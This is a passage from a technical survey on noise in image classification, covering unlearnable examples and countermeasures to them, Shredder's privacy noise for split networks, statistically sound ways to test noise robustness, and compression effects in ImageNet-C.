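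The loss is then close to zero from the start, so training changes the network's weights very little. Huang and colleagues say this is why the noise works even when each image has its own pattern, with no explicit link between noise and label. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) suggests a simpler explanation. It reports that networks trained on various kinds of unlearnable images behave more like linear classifiers, and that noise made with only linear classifiers also works. The separate patterns may therefore share a simple feature that indicates the class.

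Error-minimising noise protects only the images it is added to. When 80% of the training set had this noise, accuracy was still about 87%, compared with 84.3% for a network trained on the clean 20% alone, so the protected images added very little. The noise can still be useful to an individual. In a face-recognition test with 10,575 people, 50 of whom had protected photographs, the network recognised those 50 only 16% of the time and the others 86%. It was still good at telling whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned to compare faces from other people's photographs.

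Adversarial training has also weakened the protection. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy on fully protected CIFAR-10 data to about 85%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) therefore optimises the noise against a network undergoing adversarial training. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), adversarial training on a newer kind of protected image reached 74.5%, 21.5 points below training on the originals. The paper calls such a model largely unusable, which seems too strong. Part of the gap probably comes from adversarial training itself, which tends to lower accuracy on unprotected data too.

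Ordinary JPEG compression is a countermeasure that takes less computation. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reports that it raised the accuracy of networks trained on four kinds of protected images by 38% on average. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) finds that the protection of older methods generally collapses when several types of countermeasure are tried, and proposes a version that holds up better. But nobody can update the noise in a photograph after it is published, so someone who wants to train on it can wait for a better countermeasure.

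### Hiding information in intermediate features

Noise can also hide private details from a classifier's owner while leaving the classification intact. *Shredder* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2019) splits a trained network between a phone and a remote server without retraining either part. The phone computes the first layers, adds noise to the resulting features and sends them to the server, which computes the rest.

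Random noise as large as the features' own variation would do serious damage, but Shredder avoids much of this by learning the noise. It starts with random values n₁, n₂, … and adjusts them to minimise

classification loss − α(|n₁| + |n₂| + …).

The first term keeps the answers correct, the second rewards larger noise, and α sets the balance between them. Because the later layers stay fixed, the noise can grow in directions that have little effect on their output.

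The researchers measured privacy by mutual information, an estimate of how many bits the transmitted features reveal about the input. Across five image networks and one text network, mutual information fell by between 62% and 94%, while accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.0 points. The paper reports an average reduction of 74.7%, but the six individual reductions average 72.1%. Once the noise had removed most of the information irrelevant to the task, further noise lowered accuracy sharply.

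These averages don't guarantee privacy for any one user, and the noise is only partly random. Shredder stores 20 learned patterns, each as a Laplace distribution plus the rank order of the pattern's values. For every new input, it picks one of the 20, draws fresh numbers and arranges them in the stored order. If a pattern has 10,000 values, the middle one varies between draws by only about 1% of the distribution's scale. Someone who obtained the 20 orders might be able to subtract most of the noise.

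Mireshghallah and colleagues also tested whether the noise stopped one classifier from identifying celebrities but let another recognise their gender. They seem to have trained the identity classifier before adding the noise. The work on blurred faces suggests that an identity classifier retrained on noisy features would do better.

### Testing whether a noise lowers accuracy

A test should start with one fixed classifier and one fixed set of images, large enough to represent the task, because the effect of noise varies so much between images that a handful could support almost any conclusion. In *Neural Network Security*, Guiga and Roscoe added noise only to pixels that seemed unimportant, since they wanted to hide a network's weights without changing its answers. VGG-19 still recognised a butterfly in every trial with 7,894 noisy pixels, but misclassified a dalmatian in every trial with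 only 2,623.

Two types of noise can be compared by adjusting their strengths until the changes they make to the images have the same average length after clipping. Matching the nominal σ isn't enough, because clipping shortens the noise. On a fully white pixel, it cancels every upward change, which removes half of the average squared change and shortens the noise to 71% of its intended length. Clipping likewise cancels downward changes on black pixels, so bright and dark images receive less noise than grey ones.

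The noise should also be added while pixel values are scaled between 0 and 1, as Gontijo Lopes and colleagues did. Programs for ImageNet usually then divide these values by about 0.225. Noise of σ = 0.10 added after this division is equivalent to only about 0.02 on the original scale, which could make a fragile network look robust.

Testing only one noise strength is probably the most common mistake, because accuracy often stays flat as noise increases and then drops steeply. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues used six strengths from σ = 0.1 to 1.0. A sensitive network also needs tests at several weaker strengths, and a run at zero strength to check that the software reproduces the clean accuracy.

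The result also has a sampling error. If a classifier is right on a share p of N images, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

At 76% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24/10,000) = 0.0043, or 0.43 percentage points, so the 95% range is about ±0.84 points. With 500 images, it is 1.9 points.

Comparing accuracy on the same images with and without noise gives a more precise result. Suppose noise turns 500 correct answers out of 10,000 into errors and 300 errors into correct answers. Accuracy falls by 2 points, and the standard error of that difference is about √(500 + 300)/10,000, or 0.28 points. With two separate sets of images, the standard error would be about 0.61 points.

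Repeating the test with several random draws shows how much the result depends on the particular noise, but it doesn't replace testing on more images. Treating ten draws on 10,000 images as 100,000 images would give a standard error of 0.14 points, which greatly understates the uncertainty about how well the result applies to new images.

The test should include at least one other kind of noise of the same length, preferably patchy, as well as noise optimised against the classifier. If only the optimised noise causes errors, the classifier is robust to ordinary noise but vulnerable to an informed attacker.

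The last step is to retrain a copy of the classifier on a mix of noisy and clean images, then test it on new images with fresh noise. If accuracy recovers, the noise had left enough information in the images, and the original classifier was unprepared for the noise. If accuracy stays low, the noise may have destroyed the information, or another network or training mix might still recover it. Hanisch and colleagues recommend trying several recognisers because the best one on clear images isn't always the best on altered ones.

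### Compressed benchmark files

Researchers sometimes compare results on noise added in memory with results on ImageNet-C's JPEG files, but the files' extra compression can change the conclusion. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues scored the same ResNet-50s on the released files and on a version of 12 corruptions without that compression. Training with Gaussian noise of σ up to 0.1 lowered the mean corruption error by about 2% of its value on the released files and by 10% on the uncompressed version.

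The two versions contain different corruptions and use different reference networks, so only the relative changes are comparable. Nearly all of the difference comes from the noise corruptions. If all three noise corruptions are among the 12, the published averages imply that training lowered the error on them by about 5% with compression and 38% without it. Training lowered the error on the other corruptions by about 1% in both versions.

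JPEG compression removes some fine detail and leaves traces of its 8×8 blocks, so compressed noise is no longer independent from pixel to pixel. A network trained on weak uncompressed noise may therefore be less robust to it. Training with stronger noise, as Rusak and colleagues did, seems to help.
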